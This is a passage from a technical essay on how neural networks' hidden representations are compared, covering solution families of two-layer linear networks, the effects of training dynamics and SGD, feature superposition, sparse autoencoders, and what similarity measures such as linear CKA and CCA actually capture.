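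- $\Gamma_1P_i$ carries irrelevant input content into the hidden layer. $\Gamma_1$ is almost arbitrary.
- $\Gamma_2P_u$ contains the weights on null input directions, which have no effect on the training data.
- $U\sqrt S\,Q^{+}$ reverses $Q$ and produces the output.
- $\Psi$ cancels any irrelevant content that overlaps the relevant hidden directions.
- $\Gamma_3(I-HH^{+})$ contains readout weights on hidden directions that the training activity never enters.

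The cancelling term is the least obvious of these. Written out, it is

$$\Psi=-U\sqrt S\,Q^{+}\Gamma_1P_i\big[(I-QQ^{+})\Gamma_1P_i\big]^{+}.$$

The bracket contains the irrelevant content that lies outside the relevant hidden directions, and its pseudoinverse recovers the irrelevant signals from that content. The rest of the formula computes what those signals would add to the output and subtracts it. Network C, from the earlier example, has hidden activity $(x_1+2x_2,\,x_2)$. Here $Q$ is the column $(1,0)^\top$, so the reversing term gives readout weights of $(1,0)$ and an output of $x_1+2x_2$. The formula gives $\Psi=(0,-2)$, and adding this to $(1,0)$ gives C's actual readout, $(1,-2)$.

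The readout can cancel a contaminating signal only if that signal also appears elsewhere in the layer. The paper states this as an inequality, requiring at least as many irrelevant dimensions to reach the hidden layer outside the relevant directions as inside them. The inequality is necessary but not quite sufficient, because the outside directions must contain the same irrelevant signals. For example, if the target is $x_1$ and the hidden activity is $(x_1+x_2,\,x_3)$, one irrelevant dimension lies inside and one outside, but no readout can remove $x_2$ using $x_3$. This stricter condition narrows the set of solutions slightly and doesn't affect the conclusions below.

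### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues then single out solutions that keep various quantities small.

| Family | What it minimises, besides the error | What stays free in the hidden activity on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | $Q$ and $\Gamma_1$ |
| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$, the size of the overall map | $Q$ and $\Gamma_1$ |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, activity plus readout weights | A rotation or reflection |
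| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$, all weights | A rotation or reflection |

The first two families differ only in how they treat null directions. A least-squares solution must give them no influence on the output, if necessary through a second cancelling term in the readout. Since null directions never occur in training, both families have the same possible activity on the training inputs $X$:

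$$H=Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X+\Gamma_1P_iX.$$

With inputs as columns, the RSM is $H^\top H$, which multiplies out to

$$X^\top\big(V\sqrt S\,Q^\top Q\sqrt S\,V^\top+V\sqrt S\,Q^\top\Gamma_1P_i+P_i\Gamma_1^\top Q\sqrt S\,V^\top+P_i\Gamma_1^\top\Gamma_1P_i\big)X.$$

The data determine $X$, $V$, $S$ and $P_i$ but not $Q$ or $\Gamma_1$. If the layer has at least as many units as there are observed input directions, the expression in brackets can be any positive definite matrix on those directions, because the readout can compute any linear function of the input from a layer that retains all of it. With $r$ relevant and $k$ irrelevant directions, the RSM's formula has $(r+k)(r+k+1)/2$ free parameters.

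Minimising the norm of the weights removes this freedom. The reason is easiest to see with one unit per layer. If $w_1w_2=s$ and we want $w_1^2+w_2^2$ as small as possible, both weights must have size $\sqrt s$. For matrices, setting the derivatives of the constrained problem to zero gives the corresponding condition

$$W_2^\top W_2=W_1W_1^\top.$$

Each hidden direction must therefore have equal incoming and outgoing strength. This allows us to write $W_1=RGF^\top$ and $W_2=LGR^\top$ with the same $R$ and the same diagonal matrix $G$, where $R$, $F$ and $L$ have orthonormal columns. Their product, $LG^2F^\top$, has to equal $USV^\top$, so $G=\sqrt S$ and

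$$W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^\top,\qquad W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^\top.$$

In the RSM, $R$ appears only as $R^\top R=I$, so it drops out and leaves $X^\top VSV^\top X$, which the training data completely determine. The irrelevant term is also gone, because carrying irrelevant content into the hidden layer makes the weights larger without reducing the error.

For the minimum representation norm, the balance condition is $W_2^\top W_2=HH^\top$, and the same steps give $H=R\sqrt N\,O^\top$, where $MNO^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the network's outputs on the training data. The hidden layer's RSM is $ONO^\top$, the matrix square root of the outputs' RSM, $ON^2O^\top$. The hidden layer therefore contains only a rotated and rescaled version of the output.

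Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine its RSM, and task-agnostic if the RSM also depends on which of several equally good sets of weights the network has. The terms are slightly misleading, because a task-agnostic representation still contains everything needed for the task.

The last two families each have a unique RSM, but the two RSMs differ. Suppose the task is to reproduce two uncorrelated inputs with variances 1 and 16. The hidden variances are in the ratio 1 to 16 in the minimum-weight-norm solution and 1 to 4 in the minimum-representation-norm solution. Linear CKA between the two solutions is $65/\sqrt{17\times257}\approx0.98$. The families coincide if the inputs are white, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance.

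### What removing the irrelevant input leaves

If we replace each input $x$ by its relevant part, $P_rx$, the $\Gamma_1$ term vanishes, and the hidden activity is $Q\sqrt S\,V^\top X$ in one network and $Q'\sqrt S\,V^\top X$ in the other. An invertible linear map turns one into the other, but without a norm constraint it can be any invertible linear map. Removing the irrelevant directions reduces the free numbers in the RSM's formula from $(r+k)(r+k+1)/2$ to $r(r+1)/2$, or from 10 to 3 when there are two relevant and two irrelevant directions.

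Those few remaining numbers can greatly change linear CKA. It was 0.73 in the earlier example, where two networks output both $x_1$ and $x_2$ and carried nothing irrelevant. If one network instead has hidden activity $(10x_1,\,x_2)$ and the other $(x_1,\,10x_2)$, linear CKA drops to $200/10001\approx0.02$, while CCA is still 1.

The perfect CCA score does little to support the convergence view because of the triviality problem. The relevant part of the hidden activity equals $QS^{-1/2}U^\top\hat y$, which is just the output in other coordinates. Two such networks could differ in the strength of the relevant signals and the angles between them, and the task constrains neither. Training may still favour some strengths over others, for instance by giving easily learned features more of the variance.

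Braun and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a made-up task about 16 items in a tree of concepts. Each item's input is a random vector, and its target lists the nodes of the tree to which it belongs. A pea, for example, belongs to the nodes for living things, plants and vegetables. The RSM of the minimum-representation-norm solution shows the hierarchy clearly, while the RSM of the minimum-weight-norm solution mixes the hierarchy with accidental similarities between the random inputs. But they also found a general solution whose table of hidden activity forms a picture of an elephant.

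This example is more striking than the paper points out, because removing task-irrelevant directions may leave the elephant intact. The network has 16 inputs and 31 outputs, and a binary tree with 16 leaves has 31 nodes. If every item has its own leaf, the targets have rank 16 and no observed input direction is irrelevant. The elephant then comes entirely from $Q$.

Conversely, two networks with identical hidden activity can compute different functions, because changing the readout alone can change the output.

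### Comparing the families by regression and RSM correlation

Braun and colleagues tested common similarity measures on simulated networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units and two outputs, trained on four random examples. They moved each network through its family in small random steps, which changed its hidden activity but kept its outputs on the training data the same. At each step they used regression to predict one network's activity from another's, both for pairs that computed the same function and for pairs that computed different ones.

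Pairs of networks with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but the type of solution mattered more. When the functions differed, scores were highest if the predicting network was a least-squares solution, lower if it had minimum representation norm, and lowest if it had minimum weight norm. When the functions were the same, the lowest scores came from predicting a task-agnostic network from a task-specific one.

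This is because a task-agnostic layer can keep all four observed input directions, whereas a task-specific layer keeps only the two relevant ones. A regression from a layer that keeps all four can predict any linear function of the observed inputs, including the hidden activity of a network with a different task. A regression from a task-specific layer can't recover the directions that layer discards. Networks A and B showed the same asymmetry earlier, with an $R^2$ of 1 when predicting A from B and only 0.10 when predicting B from A. A high regression score can therefore mean that the predicting network discarded little, and a low score can mean that it discarded information the other network kept but didn't use.

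RSMs here are tables of distances between a network's responses to each pair of inputs. Among task-agnostic solutions, the correlation between RSMs varied unpredictably during the random walk, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Among task-specific solutions, it stayed constant, though it was below 1 when one network had minimum weight norm and the other had minimum representation norm.

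Four inputs make only six pairs, so even modest changes in the RSM would cause large swings in this simulation's correlations. The size of those swings is weak evidence about realistic datasets. But the task doesn't fully determine the RSM however many examples there are, because the formula for the RSM always has free parameters.

In a related test, they trained a linear decoder on the initial hidden activity and kept it fixed as the network changed. The decoder's error rose quickly, while the network's own readout changed along with the hidden layer and kept producing the right outputs. Similarly, neuroscientists have found that the neural activity accompanying a stable behaviour in animals can change over time.

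### An elephant in a ReLU network

No one has a complete list of solutions for nonlinear networks, even those with two layers, so Braun and colleagues studied examples. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST, starting from small random weights. After training, the RSM for 1,024 of the images clearly showed the ten digit classes.

They then used constrained optimisation to adjust the weights until the table of hidden activity, with 1,024 units and 1,024 images, resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image had to stay the same. A network can therefore classify all its training images as before while its hidden activity looks unrelated to digits.

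This result is weaker than its linear counterpart because the constraint preserved only class labels, which many different outputs can share, and because the elephants cover only 1,024 of the 50,000 training images. The experiment also didn't separate the picture into relevant and irrelevant directions, so we can't tell how much of it would remain without the irrelevant ones.

Their other manipulations avoid the first weakness because they leave the outputs on the training data unchanged. Besides rescaling a unit's weights, as described earlier, one can add "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or change the weights on null input directions. Such changes were enough to hide the class structure in the MNIST network's RSM.

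Removing the irrelevant directions would eliminate only some of these differences. It would remove nuisance units, which contribute nothing to the output. But rescaling units by different factors, or duplicating only some of them, changes how strongly the layer represents content that the readout uses. As in the linear case, two ReLU networks could still differ a great deal, as measured by linear CKA, after we remove everything the task doesn't need.

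### What could make a network choose a task-specific representation

Many different representations can solve the same task, yet trained networks resemble each other. One explanation is that task-specific representations have some advantage. Braun and colleagues test three possible advantages: accuracy on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, and robustness to noise in the weights.

In a linear network, the error on any dataset depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so accuracy on new data can't single out one hidden representation. Among all solutions to the original task, those that do best on a second dataset differ from the least-squares map only on directions absent from the first dataset. The hidden layer can still use any suitable $Q$ and $\Gamma_1$.

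Robustness to input noise fails for the same reason. If independent noise with variance $\sigma_x^2$ affects every input, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2+c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the training data. Least-squares solutions minimise this loss, and their representations are just as free as those of general solutions.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. An error in the readout weights changes the output in proportion to the hidden activity, and an error in the input weights passes through the readout. Large activity and large readout weights both make the network fragile. If the noise in each layer has a suitably scaled variance, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

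$$\frac{1}{2P}\big(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\big).$$

This quantity defines the minimum-representation-norm family, so only solutions in that family minimise it, and they all have the same RSM. Other noise variances change the relative weight of the two terms. With white inputs and noise in both inputs and weights, the best solutions are again task-specific.

Networks A, B and C compute the same function, so input noise increases their loss equally, but weight noise does not. Adding independent noise of small variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight increases expected loss by about $1.5\sigma^2$ for A, which carries no irrelevant content, $6\sigma^2$ for B and $8\sigma^2$ for C. B's loss increases more than A's because its large second unit multiplies the noise in the readout. C's loss increases the most, even though it carries less irrelevant activity than B, because cancelling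 $x_2$ requires larger readout weights.

Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in MNIST networks trained from eight random starting points. Under input noise, only networks with altered weights on null directions did worse than the originals. Under weight noise, those networks did no worse, but rescaling units, adding nuisance units and duplicating units all made test error rise faster. Duplication had a smaller effect than the other two because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Without noise, none of the changes affected test error, which was expected for rescaling, duplication and nuisance units because they preserve the network's function on every input.

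### Which solutions training finds

We can't tell from a list of possible solutions which ones training reaches. Ordinary classifier training doesn't produce the elephant representations, for example. If gradient descent always ended among the task-specific solutions, networks trained from different seeds would agree, and the other solutions would be of only mathematical interest.

Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "ignores the question of how a specific solution could be attained in practice". They answer that the advantages of task-specific representations fit a common account of gradient descent called implicit regularisation, in which training favours certain solutions even when no term in the loss does. Networks may then agree because training favours small norms or robustness to weight noise. Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of training and not a general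 principle, so inferring a shared representation from a shared function requires showing that the bias was at work.

This reply is reasonable, but it changes the question from whether trained networks agree to whether the task makes them agree. Trained networks may still agree closely even if the reply is right. Other work on linear networks describes the role of training more precisely.

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the learning dynamics of two-layer linear networks exactly, for white inputs and for initial weights that satisfy

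$$W_2^\top W_2-W_1W_1^\top=\lambda I.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much larger one layer's weights are than the other's. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps this difference at its initial value. If $\lambda=0$, the network learns a task-specific representation. Otherwise, the layer with large initial weights becomes task-agnostic and the one with small initial weights becomes task-specific.

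For a network with the same number of inputs, hidden units and outputs, their solution gives the final strength of each direction in the hidden layer. If the task's map has strength $s$ in some direction, the squared strength of the input weights there is $\sqrt{s^2+\lambda^2/4}-\lambda/2$. For two directions with $s=3$ and $s=1$, the squared strengths are 3 and 1 when the layers are balanced ($\lambda=0$). With $\lambda=-10$, where the input weights are much larger than the output weights, they are about 10.8 and 10.1. The second network represents both directions almost equally, so its RSM mostly reflects the similarities between the raw inputs.

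"Task-agnostic" has a slightly different meaning here, because the final RSM depends only on the data and $\lambda$. Two networks with different seeds but the same $\lambda$ therefore end up with the same RSM, even when it reflects almost nothing about the task. Dominé and colleagues show that a standard way of choosing random initial weights approximately satisfies the condition on $\lambda$ in very wide networks. High similarity between seeds could therefore come from the inputs passing through a layer that training barely changed. When Dominé and colleagues instead started both layers of a network of ordinary width with large random weights, the final RSMs had no visible structure.

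These results assume smooth gradient descent on the whole training set. In practice, networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. According to Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, the randomness can be enough to make linear networks agree. They model it as a penalty on the average squared gradient of single examples:

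$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb E\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ the size of the steps. As $\eta$ approaches zero, the penalty no longer competes with the loss, but it still decides between equally good solutions.

At most minima of the ordinary loss, networks' representations don't align, because later weights can undo any invertible change to a layer. But such a change affects the gradients. The gradient for a layer's weights is large when either the incoming activity or the error signal at the layer's output is large, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A single balance between the two minimises the total gradient size, and only rotations preserve that balance. Ziyin and Chuang prove that the layers of any two networks at this balance have the same RSM up to a constant factor, even if the networks have different depths and widths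 and receive differently transformed versions of the inputs.

The penalty is closely related to robustness against weight noise. For two layers, suppose the targets contain random errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $N_o$ outputs. At a solution, the penalty is then proportional to

$$\sigma^2\big(N_o\,\mathbb E\lVert h\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2\,\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\big).$$

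Apart from a constant, this is also the loss that equal noise in every weight would cause. So in this case SGD selects for the property Braun and colleagues identified, without anyone adding noise to the weights.

An experiment in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) supports the theorem. Two deep linear networks, trained independently on randomly transformed MNIST images, became perfectly aligned at every pair of layers. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to nonlinear networks.

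The theorem needs strong assumptions. The random errors in the targets must be independent of the inputs, and this assumption fails whenever a network makes larger mistakes on some inputs than on others. The proof concerns the minima of the penalised loss and doesn't show that SGD reaches them. Without the penalty, as in smooth gradient descent, the initial imbalance between layers persists and two networks generally don't align.

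Ziyin and Chuang also find that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, breaks perfect alignment. This is compatible with the result that small weights fix the RSM, because the two results concern different comparisons. Under weight decay, the hidden layers depend on how the inputs are transformed, so two networks that receive different versions of the data disagree, but networks of the same design that see the same data and differ only in their seed would still agree.

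Some evidence from nonlinear image classifiers fits the idea that training removes part of the freedom the task leaves in the representation. Kapoor and colleagues found that a general linear mapping between networks trained from different seeds did only slightly better than a rotation. If training picked solutions at random, the invertible map between their task-relevant parts could stretch some directions far more than others, so a rotation should do much worse than a general linear mapping. But neither mapping came close to a perfect match in deeper layers, so those networks don't share the common RSM that the linear theory predicts for task-specific solutions.

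## The view that networks share features but encode them differently

The imperfect matches in deeper layers may arise because the networks encode the same content in forms that no linear mapping can match. If a layer stores more features than it has units, the features have to share directions, and two networks can assign features to directions differently. On this view, a low similarity score may reflect different encodings of the same features, even if neither network carries irrelevant content or content the other lacks.

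### More features than units

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature's value to within a chosen error. Overlap is unavoidable once features outnumber units, because $m$ units have room for only $m$ mutually orthogonal directions. Overlap causes interference, meaning that reading out one feature also picks up some of the others.

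The definition concerns directions because looking at individual units can be misleading. If a two-unit layer has one feature per unit, rotating its activity by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features. The feature directions are still orthogonal, though, and rotating back separates the features again. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance are unaffected by such a rotation, but they are affected by differences in how the directions overlap.

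Features can be recovered if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Shi and colleagues give the smallest case, a single unit with activity $z_1-z_2$, where each feature is 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. A ReLU decoder reads positive activity as $z_1$ and negative activity as $z_2$, and it errs only when both features are active. This decoder explains a fraction $1-p/(1-p)$ of each feature's variance, or about 95% at $p=0.05$. The best linear decoder explains half of the variance at any $p$.

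Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, extends this to many features. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, a suitable random projection onto a number of units proportional to $k\log(n/k)$ preserves enough information to recover every feature exactly. The projection must roughly preserve distances between sparse feature vectors, and the decoder must search for a sparse set of features that would produce the activity. A single linear readout needs far more units, and the number grows almost as fast as $k^2$.

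Two networks can each store the same four features in two units, the first with hidden activity $(z_1-z_2,\;z_3-z_4)$ and the second with $(z_1-z_3,\;z_2-z_4)$. Every unit in one network then has one feature in common with every unit in the other. Linear CKA, CCA and the $R^2$ of linear regression are all 0.5. Yet ReLU decoding recovers the same four features from both networks, except on the rare inputs where two features that share a unit are active together.

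This explanation can apply only to layers with a nonlinear step between them and the output. Later units can decode the features in those layers, so two networks can share features there but appear not to match because they pack them differently. Different packing can't hide a match in the last layer, where the result of Marconato and colleagues applies.

### Irrelevant features without irrelevant directions

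Superposition also complicates setting irrelevant directions aside. Suppose the task needs only $z_1$ and $z_3$, and a separate ReLU unit reads out each. In the first network, each needed feature shares a unit with an unneeded one, so there is no direction to remove. In the second, the task doesn't use the unit carrying $z_2-z_4$, so it can be removed. Removing it lowers linear CKA between the networks from 0.5 to 0.35.

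Removing the irrelevant features from the input, by holding $z_2$ and $z_4$ at zero, instead raises linear CKA to 0.71. The activities become $(z_1,\,z_3)$ and $(z_1-z_3,\,0)$. A feature can thus be irrelevant to the task even when the network needs every direction that feature occupies. If real layers are like this, a low score after removing irrelevant hidden directions would not show that the networks represent the relevant content differently.

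### What similarity scores measure under superposition

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) study the general effect on similarity scores in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. They write a layer's activity as $y=Az$, where $z$ lists the values of $n$ features and $A$ has one row for each of the $m$ units. Column $i$ of $A$ is the direction of feature $i$. Two networks receive the same $z$ but have different matrices, $A_a$ and $A_b$. In the derivation, they assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

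The dot product between a network's responses to inputs $i$ and $j$ is

$$y_i^\top y_j=z_i^\top A^\top A z_j=z_i^\top Gz_j,\qquad G=A^\top A.$$

These dot products are the entries of the RSM, and $G$ contains the dot products between feature directions. To correlate two RSMs, multiply their corresponding entries and average over pairs of different inputs. Because $\mathbb E[z_jz_j^\top]$ is the identity matrix,

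$$\mathbb E\big[z_i^\top G_az_j\,z_j^\top G_bz_i\big]=\mathbb E\big[z_i^\top G_aG_bz_i\big]=\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b).$$

The entries average zero, so this is their covariance, and using the same network twice gives the variance. With many inputs, the correlation therefore tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(G_a^2)\operatorname{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which is the cosine similarity between $G_a$ and $G_b$ when each is treated as one long list of numbers. Linear CKA has the same limit, because the covariance between the two layers is $A_bA_a^\top$, whose squared Frobenius norm is also $\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)$.

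The features themselves no longer appear in the formula. Two networks with the same features score 1 only if those features have the same relative strengths and the same angles to one another in both networks.

To predict a number, Liu and colleagues suppose that the two arrangements are unrelated, with every entry of $A_a$ and $A_b$ drawn independently with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Each of the $m^2$ entries of $A_bA_a^\top$ is then a sum of $n$ independent products and has an expected square of $n\sigma^4$, so

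$$\mathbb E[\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)]=m^2n\sigma^4.$$

For a single network, the same kind of count gives

$$\mathbb E[\operatorname{Tr}(G^2)]=mn\big[(m+n-2)\sigma^4+\mu_4\big],$$

where $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of an entry. Dividing the first expectation by the second approximates the expected score. If $m$ is much smaller than $n$, the result is roughly $m/n$. For Gaussian entries, $\mu_4=3\sigma^4$ and the ratio is $m/(m+n+1)$. With 64 features in 16 units, that is $16/81\approx0.20$, while the simpler approximation gives 0.25.

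The other measures don't escape. Liu and colleagues' formula for regression implies an average $R^2$ of $m/n$ for these random arrangements, and mean squared CCA has the same average. With 64 features, the expected scores are:

| Units | Linear CKA, Gaussian entries | CCA and regression $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the networks have 64 units and nothing is compressed. CCA and regression both give perfect scores, but linear CKA is still only 0.50 because the random matrices stretch some directions more than others. This is the freedom Braun and colleagues described, and it is unrelated to superposition, so a low CKA score alone is poor evidence of superposition. Superposition does lower the CCA and regression scores, because each network keeps a different $m$-dimensional slice of the $n$-dimensional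 feature space.

Liu and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data with 1,000 features, of which between 2 and 64 were active at once. For each width, they averaged the scores over 200 pairs of random Gaussian matrices, and the averages closely matched the predictions. With eight active features, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 39 units, though the exact threshold for recovery may differ from this by a constant factor. At a width of 39 units, two networks with identical features would have a linear CKA of about 0.04.

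### When sharing fewer features gives a higher score

Compression can even reverse the ranking of which network pairs are more similar. In another simulation, Liu and colleagues gave two networks 1,000 features each, with 70% to 100% of them shared. They fixed the width of one network and varied the other's. Some pairs that shared only part of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had a narrower second network.

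The Gaussian formula shows why. If each network has $l$ features and shares a fraction $u$ of them with the other, the expected linear CKA is roughly

$$u\,\sqrt{\frac{m_a}{m_a+l+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{m_b}{m_b+l+1}}.$$

Suppose 50 of each network's 1,000 features are active at once, so that $k\ln(l/k)$ is about 150. A network with 450 units and one with 150 units score 0.20 if they share all their features. Two networks with 450 units each score 0.22 even if they share only 70% of their features, because the extra width raises the score more than the unshared features lower it.

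Networks that differ only in their seed have equal widths, so this effect can't distort comparisons among them. It matters when researchers compare pairs of large networks with pairs of small ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may score as more similar partly because they compress their features less, rather than because they share more features.

### Matching units one to one

Encoding features differently lowers scores more directly when single units are compared. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) studied the one-to-one pairing of units described earlier, scored by the pairs' average correlation. If each unit in one network carries a single feature and each unit in the other mixes $q$ features equally, the best pairs correlate at only $1/\sqrt q$, or 0.58 for three features. If both networks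 mix features in pairs, but one groups them as (1,2), (3,4) and the other as (2,3), (4,5), matched units share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

They also proved that the score returns to 1 if one first recovers the features exactly from both networks. They tried this in practice with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE maps a layer's activity to a larger set of numbers, called latents, keeps only a few of them active, and learns to rebuild the activity from those. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature.

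The first test used toy models, small networks that compress 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was nonzero 10% of the time, and errors on some features were weighted more heavily than errors on others. For each width, Longon and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds. They could check that the arrangements differed by reading from the weights how each unit mixes the features. Among the features both networks had kept, almost no unit's mixture matched that of any unit in the other network at better than 0.5.

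Replacing the units with SAE latents greatly increased the matching score in networks with 16 and 32 units. With 32 units, where both networks kept nearly all 64 features, the score came close to 1. With 8 units, the score fell. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two small networks had kept different features. Eight units may also have been too few to recover the features, since on average 6.4 were active at once, which makes $k\ln(n/k)$ about 15. If the small networks did keep different features, their disagreement is a real difference in content, and better decoding would not remove it.

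Latents are sparser and more numerous than units, which might by itself make good pairs easier to find. To control for this, Longon and colleagues matched the latents of randomly initialised SAEs on one network with the trained latents of the other. This accounts for gains that any large sparse expansion would give, but it is less informative about gains that come from training both SAEs, because only one of the two SAEs in each comparison is trained.

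### Image classifiers trained from different seeds

Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet from different seeds, and compared the two networks in each pair at an intermediate and a deep layer. For the transformers, SAE latents matched better than units at both depths, with a larger gain in the deep layer. For the ResNets, latents matched better than units in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one.

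They suggest the pattern arises because deeper layers hold more complex and therefore sparser features, which suit superposition, while the intermediate ResNet layer may have little to disentangle. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A gain in unit matching is also weak evidence for superposition specifically, because units can mix features for other reasons. Shi and colleagues describe theoretical work in which random initial weights favour the same unit for several features, so the unit mixes them even when the layer has enough dimensions to represent each separately.

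Linear regression is a better test here because it can already undo any mixing that leaves the directions linearly separable. Longon and colleagues found that SAE latents from one network generally predicted the other network's raw units better than the first network's raw units did. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting units from units, except in the toy model with 32 units.

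Disentangling only the predictor should help if its latents are the true features, because the other network's units are then linear mixtures of them, which regression can learn. But if both sets of latents were the same features, predicting one from the other should work at least as well. Longon and colleagues attribute the shortfall to reconstruction errors, which accumulate when an SAE processes both sides. They may be right, but the latents could also help because they are a larger, nonlinear set of predictors, even if they aren't features that the networks share. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have built new representations instead of disentangling existing ones.

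Liu and colleagues report a similar advantage for two pretrained image models, DINO, which learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. These models differ in much more than their seed. Across 630 pairs of layers, one layer's latents usually predicted the other layer's activity better than raw activity did. This is consistent with superposition, but the SAEs were trained to reconstruct each layer's activity from the other layer's latents, which favoured the latents, so the result would not be surprising even without superposition.

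### Are the features sparse, uncorrelated and recoverable?

The theory treats a layer as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each feature. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and some concepts occupy several dimensions. Comparing lists of single directions would give wrong results for such cases, and no one knows how common they are.

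A bigger problem is the assumption that features are uncorrelated, because real features occur together, as wheels and roads do. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words in internet texts. The networks arranged features according to which ones were often active together, so that interference between active features could reinforce the right answer. If the arrangement follows the statistics of the data, two networks trained on the same data should arrange their features similarly.

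Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) measured this across seeds in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained networks on an artificial task, deciding which of up to 90 classes had the most evidence in the input, with a third as many hidden units as classes. They computed the angles between all pairs of class directions in each of ten networks trained from different seeds, then correlated these angles between networks. The correlation was only about 0.17 when the inputs were independent, 0.25 to 0.47 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.80 to 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes in a ring.

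In image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, the same comparison gave 0.80 to 0.99. The directions compared there are the readout's class vectors, where networks with similar outputs are most expected to agree, so the result is weak evidence about earlier layers. Still, it suggests that independent random arrangements are a worst case. Liu and colleagues accept that their calculation may not apply to networks with common biases.

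The linear CKA of 0.97 between Nanda and colleagues' two ResNet18s supports the same conclusion. Under the random Gaussian model, the expected score for a pair with at least as many features as units is at most about 0.5. The high-variance part of the two networks' activity must therefore have much the same geometry, whatever features they hold in superposition. They could still pack low-variance features in unrelated ways, since those features barely affect linear CKA.

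Recovering the features is harder in practice than compressed sensing suggests, because the theorems assume that the decoder knows the feature directions, whereas an SAE has to discover them from a trained network. Liu and colleagues tested this with artificial data and two-part networks trained from different seeds to compress and recover 1,024 known features. When the SAE saw only the compressed activity, the agreement between recovered features was well above the raw score and approached what access to the true features allowed. But they gave the SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

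Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four SAE designs on artificial data they had made. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. SAEs trained on the same activity from different seeds can also learn different features. Failing to find matching latents is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different features.

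Even successful recovery of the same features from two networks is weak evidence that the networks agree. A random projection of sparse inputs satisfies the conditions of compressed sensing without any training, so two untrained layers can share every input feature in this sense. Shi and colleagues describe a similar result for computed features. In suitable random one-layer networks, a linear readout can detect whether any two given input features are both active. For shared features to explain why two trained networks behave alike, the networks' later layers must use those features, and intervening on the same feature in both networks should change their outputs in the same way.

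## Do similarity scores track the directions the task uses?

Whether a network uses a direction depends on its later layers, which none of the five similarity measures takes into account. Linear CKA weights directions by variance and CCA weights them equally, regardless of how much the output depends on them. The scores can therefore describe the task-relevant part of a layer only if the high-variance directions are also the ones the network uses.

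If the activity along one of several uncorrelated directions has variance $\lambda$, and a linear readout multiplies it by $g$, that direction adds $\lambda g^2$ to the variance of the output. Variance is a good guide to how much the readout uses a direction if $g$ is about the same for every direction, or larger for the high-variance ones. $g$ is larger for high-variance directions in the minimum-representation-norm networks that Braun and colleagues describe. The variance of each hidden direction in these networks is proportional to the square root of the output variance it produces, so ranking directions by variance also ranks them by use. In network B, $x_2$ has nine times the variance of $x_1$, but the readout multiplies $x_2$ by zero.

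### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues based their argument on gradient descent's tendency to learn along high-variance directions first, not on a claim that a direction's variance measures how much the task uses it. If training stops early, or if many solutions fit the data, the solution gradient descent reaches depends on the scale of the directions. Rescaling a direction therefore changes what the next layer is likely to learn, even though different weights could undo the rescaling.

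They also argued that scale is consistent and useful. Networks trained from different seeds have similar large principal components, so the distances between inputs are similar too, and other methods already rely on those distances. Style transfer, for instance, repaints a photograph in the style of a painting by matching activity inside a trained classifier. CCA ignores scale, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones.

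This is a good argument against CCA but a weaker one for linear CKA. It shows only that high-variance directions influence learning and tend to recur, and a network could have learned them early and later stopped using them. Kornblith and colleagues themselves noted that other weightings are possible and might suit some purposes better.

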